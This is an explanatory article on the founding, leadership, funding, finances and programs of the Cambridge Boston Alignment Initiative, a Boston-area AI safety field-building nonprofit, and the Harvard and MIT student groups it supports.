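# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative: Founding, Organization and Growth

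## How student groups at Harvard and MIT led to CBAI in 2022

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that trains and supports people who want to work on making artificial intelligence safe. It grew out of two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), and its four founders announced it on 2 December 2022. CBAI began by supporting those groups and running bootcamps in machine learning. Since 2025 it has also run paid research fellowships. Most of the record of 2022, including most of the figures, comes from the founders and their fellow organizers.

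### Alignment, field-building and the case for universities

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers have to turn what they want into something a training process can score, and a system may score well while doing something they never wanted. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), MIT AI Alignment's syllabus for beginners, covers this gap between the intended goal and the measurable one under "outer alignment". For example, YouTube trained its recommendation algorithm to maximize user engagement, and the algorithm ended up recommending more and more extreme videos. This familiar example appears in *AI safety university groups*, a June 2022 post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. People who worry about alignment expect such failures to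 matter more as systems grow more capable, and they doubt that methods which keep a simple model safe will work on an advanced one.

Field-building is work that brings people into a research field and trains, funds and connects them. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it broadly, as anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". In practice it means courses, reading groups, offices, retreats, grants and introductions. Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes the nonprofit's share of this work as supporting existing researchers while lowering the barriers for newcomers.

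Supporters recruit at universities because students are still choosing careers. The post *AI safety university groups* said that the field badly needed more people and that most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. It counted only 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities in mid-2022, compared with more than 80 effective altruism groups. A later note put the AI safety count at about 30 by November. In an article by Georgia Tech, Yixiong Hao, who co-directs a student group there, said he thought he could do little directly about AI risk in the next three to five years and had more leverage in persuading talented people to work on it.

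There is some evidence that the approach works. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named involvement in a university group more often than any other influence on their careers. But the survey covered only people who had already entered the field, so it doesn't show how many group members went elsewhere or how many respondents would have entered the field without a group. Chin and Rodskog are also advocates for such groups, since they run a project to start them.

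### The Harvard AI Safety Team, spring 2022

Alexander "Xander" Davies, who studied computer science at Harvard, founded HAIST, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that he started the group after he took up machine learning research and encountered the argument that increasingly powerful AI might pose serious risks to humanity.

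For a full semester beforehand, students had run reading groups and weekly dinners and handed out *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Davies credited this outreach with much of HAIST's success, because it supplied people to invite.

Nikola, tlevin and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Actual Value from "Info Value"*, describe a *Precipice* reading group at Harvard whose new format drew very few people in spring 2022. They blamed a structure that felt impersonal and held nobody accountable. (tlevin is Trevor Levin, later a founder of CBAI.) HAIST's organizers instead emailed individual invitations to people they knew were interested in AI safety and followed up with each one, and nearly everyone joined. Davies also wrote to most members before most meetings and asked them to tell him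 if they could not come.

The group met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30. Instead of reading in advance, members spent about half of each meeting silently reading the week's papers, usually from printed copies, and then discussed them. This made it easy to attend and meant that everyone had done the reading. Topics included interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and how to elicit the knowledge stored in a model. Guest researchers sometimes spoke. Davies thought their visits mainly helped by showing newer members that people did this work for a living. He also doubted that the format would have worked without a few members who already knew the subject well enough to choose the readings.

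As a rough filter, HAIST admitted only people who were considering a career in alignment. By the end of June 2022 it had more than 15 active members, and Davies reported that nearly all of them were seriously considering such careers. Because the group selected for this, Davies's report is weak evidence that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

Davies and his colleagues also focused HAIST's website and meetings on research, with little general talk of existential risk, because they wanted alignment to attract people as an interesting technical problem as well as an important one. They expected this to bring in members with differing motives, build research skills and give the group some legitimacy, which the alignment community had little of among academics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics'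 old distrust of that community to the suspicion one feels toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

### The expansion of autumn 2022

At MIT, students had already organized some AI safety activities under the name of the local effective altruism group, and some MIT students read papers with HAIST. MAIA became a separate club during 2022. Davies and seven co-authors described that autumn in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which they posted on the same day as the CBAI announcement. They wrote that one weekly reading group of about 15 students had become two large organizations in three months.

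Most of the growth came from an introductory course. The organizers adapted it from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In the standard version, participants were expected to prepare for about two and a half hours before each 90-minute discussion. At Harvard and MIT, they did all the reading during two-hour meetings, and the course ran for ten weeks instead of seven. The organizers advertised through the mailing lists and course sites of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends.

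More than 230 people applied. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 of them (roughly 46 percent) were still attending at the beginning of December. The groups initially averaged ten people, while the standard program recommended four to six, and a reader who commented on the post wondered whether their size had driven people away. Two smaller courses on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. The same reader suspected that those 15 had already been interested in the subject, which would make them a poor guide to what a larger course could achieve.

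The organizers started several other things that autumn:

- A research program paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance.
- Two retreats, which Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan organized, drew 85 different people. That total included facilitators, mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations as well as students.
- HAIST opened an office near its members, where it held almost all of its meetings and where people came to work and socialize.

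More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them almost full time. Nearly all the facilitators had done research on the topic they taught, and most were doctoral students. The organizers judged the retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each said they had become much more likely to pursue careers in alignment or related fields. People may well overstate such intentions at the end of an intense weekend, and in December it was too early for the organizers to check.

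### What went wrong, and what a permanent organization could fix

The organizers wrote in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that attrition had been much higher at MIT than at Harvard, although they published no separate figures. They were unsure why more people had dropped out at MIT, but noted that MAIA had started its programs later, that fewer groups of friends had joined together, and that MIT students might have disliked the reading-group format. MAIA also had no office, so its meetings moved between classrooms.

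The organizers had planned to spend more time that autumn on machine learning skills and research, but strong applications led them to enlarge the beginners' course instead, so members who already knew the basics had too little to do, especially at MIT. The research program did not begin until late October, and most of its students did not get much research done. Many beginners named recent interpretability work as their favorite part of the course, but it came too late, in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. Organizers often did not know who was doing what, and some duplicated each other's work.

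A permanent organization could meet some of these needs. When the founders announced CBAI, they named office space, advanced programs and research among the things the Boston area lacked. Office space is the clearest case, since a lease needs steady money and someone to sign it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later gave CBAI a grant specifically to rent space for MAIA.

It is fairly safe to infer that CBAI could also fix the weak management. Two of the jobs the founders advertised were in operations, and CBAI's profile on the funding site Manifund, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, now lists administrative support for the student groups among its services. It also lists fiscal sponsorship, in which a tax-exempt nonprofit receives and manages money for a group without that status.

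Continuity was probably another reason to create a permanent body, though the founders did not give this reason either. Davies and HAIST's deputy director, Max Nadeau, were both in Harvard's class of 2023 and due to graduate within months. Successors can be hard to find. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an organizer elsewhere recalls taking charge while already busy and stressed, because it felt as if no one else would. That group had tried to attract students who liked research and had not looked for people who liked organizing. As early as June 2022, Harvard's effective altruism group wanted someone to work full time on AI safety field-building.

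Other problems had little to do with the lack of a permanent organization. Paid staff could not make MIT students enjoy reading groups, and the student organizers could move the interpretability papers to an earlier week themselves.

### The announcement of 2 December 2022

Jeyapragasan posted the announcement, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, on the EA Forum about five hours before the student groups' update appeared there. The announcement gave only the founders' first names: Kuhan (Jeyapragasan), Trevor (Levin), Xander (Davies) and Alexandra (Bates). Levin had studied in Harvard's joint program in law and public policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Trevor Levin*.

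Their stated aim was to increase the number of talented researchers working to reduce risks from AI. They proposed to support infrastructure, research and outreach in the Boston area for both alignment and governance. CBAI was already working with HAIST and MAIA and preparing a machine learning bootcamp for January 2023.

In a short argument for Boston, the founders called the area particularly important for building a community of students and researchers interested in AI safety. They noted that the local community had grown rapidly in recent months and listed what it still lacked, including jobs and internships. They did not compare Boston with other places or explain what made it special, though the presence of Harvard and MIT presumably seemed reason enough. The organizers' own count also showed growth. Chin and Rodskog, writing in 2026, rank MAIA and HAIST (since renamed the AI Safety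 Student Team, or AISST) among the field's strongest sources of recruits.

The autumn's research program gave little support to the bolder premise that undergraduate and graduate students "can quickly start doing valuable work" on AI risk. One organizer, replying to comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, guessed that almost none of the participants had done research before and that most of the program's value came from what they learned. The organizer had told students that some of the projects were probably useless for alignment. The program lasted only about six weeks, and a few students did help mentors with existing projects. Still, the early evidence suggested that CBAI would be more useful for training students than for producing immediate research.

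When CBAI went public, its founders were still hiring full-time generalists to work in Boston. Depending on the applicant, the job might be co-director, technical director or program lead, operations director, or operations associate. The founders accepted applications on a rolling basis and promised an answer by the end of the year to anyone who applied by 14 December.

### The worry about speeding up AI

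Davies had raised an objection to this kind of work himself when he announced HAIST in June 2022. A group that introduces students to AI may lead some of them into research that produces harmful systems. It may also help bring AGI sooner, which he thought carried serious risks, and draw attention to AGI at Harvard, with unpredictable effects. To address these concerns, HAIST would aim its technical training at students who had completed an introductory course, and any such course would have to discuss the dangers of unaligned AGI.

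By December there was some evidence for the worry. In the comments on the update, the organizer who had described the research program wrote that many of the people it attracted seemed excited about AI but not much concerned with safety. That is a natural drawback of advertising alignment as an interesting technical problem. The organizer saw some benefit, since the group could try to persuade people who would otherwise have worked on AI capabilities (making systems more powerful), but thought organizers should try not to spend resources teaching machine learning to people who would work on capabilities anyway. The introductory course helped because it opened with several weeks on safety, so uninterested students could drop out before the technical part. Most of the technical part also seemed unlikely to advance capabilities.

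These safeguards depend on students either changing their minds or leaving when they hear the arguments, and the organizers had no figures on how many did. The organizers also planned to move the technical material earlier to keep more people in the course, which would give students who came only for that material less reason to leave. The founders did not discuss the problem in the CBAI announcement, although the January bootcamp would teach machine learning to students with little experience of it. The organizers asked that applicants be interested in AI safety.

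## The corporation, its leaders and its money

CBAI became a Delaware corporation on 22 December 2022, 20 days after its founders announced it. The date comes from a Delaware certificate attached to the California Secretary of State's *Statement and Designation* (2025), the form CBAI used to register in California as an out-of-state nonprofit. CBAI's principal office is on the second floor of 66 Church Street in Cambridge.

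The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized CBAI as tax-exempt in November 2023, according to two nonprofit directories, Holdings (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*) and PlainCharity. CBAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

The eleven-month gap probably explains why sources disagree about when CBAI began. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, gives 2023 as the year of formation, which fits the tax ruling. CBAI itself dates its work to late 2022 in a 2026 job advertisement, *Workshops and Events Lead*. The earlier year is the better answer because CBAI existed legally, had a name and was preparing a program by the end of December 2022, and it received several grants before the IRS ruling.

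### A new legal purpose

US tax-exempt organizations describe their purpose in an annual return, usually Form 990, which also covers their income, spending, officers and pay. Several databases republish parts of CBAI's returns. Lucido's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* lists the mission for 2023 as "charitable and educational activities". Grantable, a database of grants and grantmakers, gives a longer version for 2024, which adds scientific activities and ends with "including primarily conducting research".

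The longer text refers to an "amended and restated certificate of incorporation", so CBAI had changed its charter as well as the description on its tax return. The date of the amendment is unclear. On 21 January 2025 CBAI still described its business as "Charitable and Educational" in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2025), but that short label on a form may have left out the rest.

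Most of the money CBAI received in 2024 was for the student groups at Harvard and MIT rather than for research, and a smaller part paid for a cybersecurity bootcamp. The new wording fits CBAI's later work better, since the paid research fellowships began in the summer of 2025. By 2026 CBAI was describing itself in job advertisements as "a nonprofit research organization" that produced original research and supported other people's through fellowships.

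### Who has run CBAI

Only two of CBAI's four founders appear among the officers and directors in its 2024 return, as Grantable reproduces it. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was president and Trevor Levin was secretary. Sam Marks was a board member. CBAI reported that each of the three worked one hour a week and was not paid.

The treasurers did more. Annie Barnett, who held the post until June 2024, worked 40 hours a week and was paid $38,440. Carson Ezell, who took over that month, worked five hours a week and was paid $8,143. The accounts of an organization this size would take far less than 40 hours a week, so Barnett was probably managing other things as well. After June no listed officer worked more than five hours a week, so either Barnett stayed on without the title or employees who were not officers ran CBAI for the rest of the year.

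In January 2025 CBAI told California that Jeyapragasan was its chief executive officer, Levin its secretary and Ezell its chief financial officer. California's form has set titles for the main officers, and "chief executive officer" may only be its equivalent of "president". Jeyapragasan's one hour a week in the previous year suggests that he had a board role rather than running CBAI from day to day, unless his job changed over the winter.

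By 2026 CBAI had a director of programs and a director of operations. According to CBAI's job advertisement *Fellowship Operations Associate*, the associate reports to the director of programs and works with the director of operations on bookkeeping and the budget. The research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their projects, meet every week with "program leadership", according to CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety*. The events lead reports to "CBAI leadership". None of these advertisements mentions an executive director or gives either director's name. The two directors very likely handle the daily work between them, but it is unclear who has the final say below the board.

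CBAI planned to "quadruple our team" in 2026. It did not publish the number of staff it started from, so the plan cannot be turned into a headcount, and the advertisements do not show how many jobs it filled. The salaries give some idea of the cost:

| Job advertised in 2026 | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| Research manager | $100,000–$145,000 |
| Workshops and events lead | $80,000–$100,000 |
| Fellowship operations associate | $70,000–$90,000 |

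Hiring one person for each job would cost between $250,000 and $335,000 a year before benefits and payroll taxes, or 23 to 30 percent of CBAI's total spending in 2024. CBAI also offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate and said it might pay the right events lead much more than the advertised range.

### Grants from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended almost all of the known grants to CBAI. It chooses the recipients, but other organizations often pay the grants, including Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (which manages money for donors).

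Several of the grant descriptions have no date, so some of the dates below are inferences. Good Ventures' *General Support for MIT AI Alignment* dates one large award to December 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field-Building* dates another to March 2023. Open Philanthropy often mentioned its previous support when it announced a new grant, which helps to date the workshops. For example, it wrote in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024* that the award followed support in December 2023. Payments listed in Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on the payers' tax returns, give the year of two more awards. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship* is the source for the 2025 award.

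| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Two grants for machine learning bootcamps and a student research program | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the Harvard and MIT groups | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023, after March | $550,000 | Outreach and education for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
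| 2023 or 2024 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST (formerly HAIST) and MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $180,000 | Bootcamp on cybersecurity | Grantable |
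| 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | $350,000 | Summer Research Fellowship | Good Ventures |
| Date unknown | $143,751 | Office space for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |

These awards total about $4.01 million. Five of them, worth $2.63 million (65 percent), were solely for the student groups or for outreach to Harvard students, and part of the March 2023 grant was also for the groups. The fellowship award was less than a tenth of the total.

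The total is approximate because the announced amounts do not always match the payments. Open Philanthropy announced $284,629 for the bootcamps and the student research program, but its affiliate, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, reported paying $319,600 for an alignment bootcamp and a research program in 2023. The Action Fund also paid $404,546 for "AI safety community-building work", about $17,000 more than the March 2023 award. It may have topped up some of the grants. A further payment of $33,620, for "university organizing", does not match any single award in the table.

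### Income, spending and reserves

CBAI took in more than it spent in both 2023 and 2024. The first, second and fourth rows below are figures from its returns, as Grantable reproduces them, and the other rows are calculated from those figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,497,763 | $1,968,408 |
| Expenses | $1,128,480 | $1,106,851 |
| Surplus | $369,283 | $861,557 |
| Assets at year end | $374,343 | $1,361,474 |
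| Months of that year's spending covered by assets | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Lucido lists the same revenue and assets for 2023, after rounding, but lists expenses as zero, which must be an error. CBAI was only nine days old when 2023 began, so if it had spent nothing that year, it would have ended with about $1.5 million. It actually held $374,343, which is within about $5,000 of the surplus in the table.

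Revenue rose by 31 percent in 2024 while spending fell by 2 percent, leaving about 44 percent of that year's revenue unspent. Some of this surplus may have been intended for later work. Nonprofits often record a grant as income when they receive the commitment, even if the money is for the following year, and CBAI received two very large awards for operating costs in 2024.

The figure of 14.8 months also makes CBAI look safer than it was, because it counts all assets, some of which CBAI may have owed to others. CBAI's assets grew by $987,131 during 2024, about $126,000 more than its surplus, which suggests that its debts and other obligations also grew. The two surpluses total $1,230,840, enough for a little over 13 months of spending at the 2024 rate.

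A more serious limit is that much of the money was for the student groups. The awards of $612,470 for MAIA and $1,170,000 for both groups equal 91 percent of CBAI's 2024 revenue. CBAI could not have freely used what remained of them to pay for a fellowship or a new research manager. If the whole 2024 surplus was for the groups, CBAI had only the 2023 surplus for everything else, and some of that may have been for the groups too. The 2023 surplus would have covered four months of the organization's total spending, or more if used only for CBAI's own programs, which cost less than that total.

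When Grantable updated its data in April 2026, it had no CBAI returns later than 2024, so the effect of the fellowships and new hiring on CBAI's reserves is still unknown. The $350,000 award for the 2025 fellowship could not have paid for the expansion planned for 2026, so CBAI must have had other money or expected to raise it.

### Reliance on one funder

According to Grantable, CBAI had three funders in 2023 and 2024: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the Good Ventures Foundation. All three appear to have been paying out Open Philanthropy's grants. The community foundation's 2023 payment of $550,000 equals the grant for outreach at Harvard, and its 2024 payment of $1,849,420 equals the sum of three other grants ($612,470, $66,950 and $1,170,000).

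The three bodies reported paying CBAI $3,527,084 over the two years, and CBAI reported revenue of $3,466,171. The difference of about $61,000 is probably because the payers and CBAI recorded some grants in different years or because CBAI returned some money. Either way, CBAI is unlikely to have had another large donor in those years.

The match is even closer for 2023 alone if CBAI counted the Good Ventures payment of $151,678, which Grantable lists under 2024, as 2023 income. Open Philanthropy's money would then account for all but $99 of that year's revenue. CBAI accepts public donations through the Every.org page *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, but on these figures gifts from other donors were negligible in its first full year.

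Such reliance is common among young organizations in a small field, and it let CBAI rent offices and pay staff without spending much of its first two years on fundraising. But a single change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could hurt CBAI and both student groups at once. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* names CBAI as MAIA's parent organization and Coefficient Giving as its funder, so MAIA could not count on either to replace the other's support. CBAI's reserves would give it some time to find new donors, though less if its payroll has grown as planned.

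### An officer who worked for the funder

Levin joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023 and has worked there since on grants and strategy for US AI policy, according to his staff profile. He was also CBAI's secretary in 2024 and was still listed in that role in January 2025. His profile mentions that he co-founded CBAI but not that he stayed on as an officer. In 2024, CBAI received about $2.03 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Action Fund.

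Several facts make this overlap less concerning. CBAI reported no pay for Levin in 2024, so he had no visible financial stake in the grants. Most of CBAI's awards fell under Open Philanthropy's program for building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, while Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team. The first bootcamp grants and the March 2023 award came before Open Philanthropy hired him. But he owed loyalty to both organizations, and his colleagues were deciding whether to fund a group that he had helped found and still helped govern.

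Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose close friendships, former employers and other ties that might affect their judgment. The legal team then proposes a remedy, such as informing the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator step aside. The policy discourages staff from joining grantees' boards but allows it "under certain conditions", and suggests that they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

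The rule on boards may be newer than most of CBAI's grants. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, has no heading for board service in its table of contents, although Open Philanthropy may have had an unpublished internal rule.

Open Philanthropy's public descriptions of the CBAI grants do not mention Levin's position, a disclosure or a recusal. The descriptions are only a few sentences long, and disclosure is an internal matter under the policy, so the omission is not evidence that anyone broke the rules. But outsiders cannot check how Open Philanthropy handled the conflict, which one sentence in each description would have been enough to explain.

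## Support for student groups, bootcamps and workshops

Most of CBAI's known grant money was for the student groups at Harvard and MIT, and CBAI handles it as their fiscal sponsor. CBAI has also taught machine learning at its own bootcamps and held workshops for students, group organizers and researchers. Far more is publicly known about what these programs offer than about what attendees did afterward.

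### How the sponsorship works

CBAI named both MAIA and AISST as groups it sponsors in CBAI's *Operations Associate*, a job advertisement from August 2026. The arrangement works as follows:

1. A donor gives money to CBAI for a named group. Open Philanthropy did this several times, for example when it recommended a grant to CBAI for MAIA's operating costs and office space.
2. CBAI holds the money. In general practice the sponsor legally owns it and must spend it within the limits the donor set. The exact terms between CBAI and the two groups are not public.
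3. CBAI signs leases and pays bills. The lease is documented for Harvard, where Open Philanthropy gave CBAI money to rent an office for HAIST. At MIT, the operations associate tracks MAIA's expenses and helps ensure that its spending complies with the terms of its grants.
4. CBAI employs staff to help the groups. The operations associate spends between half and three quarters of a full-time job on MAIA during semesters and about a quarter at other times. It is unclear whether CBAI also pays any of the groups' own organizers.
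5. The groups run their programs. The associate orders meals, prints readings, books rooms and draws up schedules, while MAIA's leaders do the organizing.

Sponsors commonly keep a percentage of each gift to cover their costs, but CBAI's public descriptions of the arrangement do not mention a fee. The public can also give through CBAI's donation page, which describes its support for both groups. Those gifts go to CBAI because it is the charity.

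### Who decides what

MAIA calls CBAI its parent organization, which suggests more control than the known facts support. MAIA is a recognized MIT student group with its own executive board and a faculty advisor, Max Tegmark. The board admits members case by case, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. CBAI's operations associate reports to both MAIA's director and CBAI's director of operations, so MAIA directs part of that employee's time. A CBAI employee leads participant selection for the groups' joint retreats, working with both groups.

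CBAI still has a good deal of power because it holds the grants and could presumably refuse expenses that break the grants' terms. It is not publicly known who approves the groups' budgets, whether CBAI has a say in choosing their directors, or what would happen in a dispute. Even less is known about how AISST and CBAI divide these decisions.

### The student groups since 2023

The Harvard AI Safety Team had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) by March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) used the new name in a profile of one of the group's members. The group's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* uses both names, and its email address still contains "haist". The reason for the change is unclear.

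MAIA had "hundreds of members" by August 2026, though this vague figure may include former students or people who only took a course. AISST has not published a comparable figure. Full membership in MAIA is fairly selective. Applicants must have completed MAIA's introductory course or have equivalent experience, and the application takes about an hour. They need not be MIT students, but they must live in the Boston area.

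Both groups now introduce themselves by first mentioning the danger of AI. MAIA describes itself as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", and the AI Safety Student Team writes in *Our Mission* that its purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks. The more technical pitch of 2022 attracted some people who were not very concerned about safety. The newer descriptions probably deter such people, but may also deter some who would have come to care about it.

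People still get involved mainly through the introductory courses. Each lasts eight weeks, down from ten in autumn 2022, and participants still do all the reading during the meetings.

| | MAIA's course | AISST's technical course |
|---|---|---|
| Content | AI progress, evidence of misalignment, technical methods, policy and careers | AI progress, how developers train language models, interpretability and current safety plans |
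| Background expected | None, though machine learning experience helps | Basic concepts in machine learning |
| Place | MAIA's office, or online in summer | AISST's office in Harvard Square |
| Preference | MIT students | Mostly Harvard students, with some from elsewhere |

AISST also runs an eight-week course on policy and governance, which students can take alongside the technical one. MAIA's sections have about ten participants, as in 2022, but now have two facilitators each. The summer sections have about six participants and one facilitator. Neither group has published completion figures for recent years, so it is unclear whether the shorter course or the extra facilitator has reduced dropout, which was high in 2022.

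AISST has received over a hundred applications each semester for its technical course and accepted about half. Those numbers may be old, because the page that gives them invites applications for spring 2026 but lists past courses only up to autumn 2023.

MAIA now has an office with computing resources for research, open to members at any hour. Members meet weekly to discuss recent papers and can study machine learning with paid teaching assistants. AISST's members also do their own technical and policy research. Neither group has published a full list of its members' work, so it is hard to judge how much research this support has led to.

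In spring 2026 CBAI was running five weekend retreats each academic year, up from two in 2022, and planned to increase the number to eight. The retreats were held in Essex, Massachusetts, with about 40 participants and ten guests at each. That makes about 200 places a year, though some students probably attend more than one. At past events, students built transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch and tried to replicate published papers. CBAI invites guests from AI companies and research groups as well as local academics.

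### The machine learning bootcamps

The first program CBAI organized itself was a bootcamp planned for January 2023. CBAI based it on the curriculum of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). The nonprofit Redwood Research had run MLAB in January and August 2022 to teach the skills it considered most useful for alignment research, and had no plans to run it again. Open Philanthropy paid for bootcamps in Cambridge and in Berkeley, California.

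CBAI has not published attendance or results for either camp. The results of a separate program in Cambridge, England, are easily mistaken for CBAI's. In *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*, that program's organizers reported that teams of participants and teaching assistants from their January camp had won first and second place in an interpretability hackathon. The English camp also used MLAB material, as Barnard, Hardie and colleagues explained in *Apply for the ML upskilling winter camp in Cambridge, UK*.

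Little is known about the cybersecurity bootcamp beyond the 2024 grant for it. CBAI has not published the curriculum, the number of students or anything about what they did afterward.

CBAI's current bootcamp is CAMBRIA, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment. It lasts three weeks and is based on the course materials of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a four-to-five-week program in London. Students work through programming exercises on transformers, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) and interpretability. By the end they should be able to replicate machine learning papers in PyTorch, a standard programming library.

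CAMBRIA's first edition had 20 participants. One of them, Andres Cotton, reviewed it in *CAMBRIA's 1st Edition*. Most of the others came from leading American universities, and a few traveled from as far as Australia and Vietnam with help from CBAI. Participants programmed in pairs and used almost no AI assistance until the final project, when they could use it without limit. Cotton, who had attended or worked for several other AI safety programs, recommended this one "wholeheartedly" and especially praised the teaching assistants.

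Cotton's criticisms were mostly about pace. The material was so tightly packed that students could get lost in details of the code and miss the larger ideas, and the final project was too short. Cotton suggested adding review sessions. Some of this was predictable, since CAMBRIA fits a course that normally takes at least four weeks into three. Cotton's review is the most detailed account of any CBAI bootcamp, but it comes from one satisfied participant writing just after the program ended. It cannot show whether the training led anyone to a research job.

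CBAI scheduled two editions for summer 2026, according to the events list *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*. The first was in New York from 6 to 24 July and the second in Cambridge from 10 to 28 August. Both offered housing, meals and help with travel.

Davies's early plan for HAIST was to reserve technical training for students who had already taken a course on safety. MAIA's membership rules roughly follow that plan, but CAMBRIA does not list a safety course among its prerequisites. It lists only Python and introductory linear algebra, although CBAI may consider applicants' interest in safety when it selects them.

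### Workshops for organizers and researchers

In 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to CBAI for multi-day workshops for organizers of university AI groups. These workshops could have a wide effect, since one well-trained organizer may go on to teach dozens of students. Their actual effect is unknown because CBAI has not published the programs, the number of organizers who attended or any follow-up on their groups. The third grant was about twice the size of the first, which may mean that the event had grown or only that it cost more.

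CBAI's more recent events also serve established researchers. In spring 2026 it held monthly networking evenings in Cambridge and was looking for someone to develop weekend workshops with research groups at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. It arranged a research workshop with FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, for 28 September 2026. FAR.AI's *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* describes it as an invitation-only meeting for faculty, doctoral students and other researchers to explore promising directions in AI safety.

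### The 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $140,000 to CBAI for a three-day conference, according to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the grant description. This brings CBAI's known awards to about $4.15 million. AISST members were to run the conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. They planned to invite researchers, policymakers and public intellectuals to discuss how society should adapt to future AI.

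The conference is a clear example of this sponsorship, since CBAI received the money and students organized the event. The conference also gave AISST a partner inside the university and an audience well beyond its members. The grant description was written before the event, so it doesn't include attendance, and CBAI has not published an account of the results.

### Evidence of results

The best-documented results are members' later careers. MAIA reports that members and alumni have gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several other organizations, but it does not say how many did so or how many took other paths. Many of these students were already strong programmers at MIT with an interest in AI, and some would probably have found such jobs without the group.

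*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a July 2023 forum post, tries to estimate the difference a group makes. It uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, and one of the programs it assesses is a student group at a top university "similar to HAIST, MAIA, or SAIA" (Stanford's group). The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The formula for each participant is:

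QARYs = value of the person's role × ability × total over 60 years of (research time × relevance of the topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

In the model, the benefit is the difference between this total with and without the program. In a simple example from the post, ten students each have a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years. If the program moves all of their research from irrelevant topics to relevant ones, with no other adjustments, the benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 QARYs. At a cost of $200,000, that is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

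The full model reduces the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay and also allows for differences in ability and career. It gives these results:

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One exceptionally able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
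| One exceptionally able doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The student group does well partly because some of its members are already doctoral students, who will produce research sooner than undergraduates. Its rank depends heavily on how much later research is discounted. It comes first among the four student programs at a very high discount rate and ties for last at a very low one.

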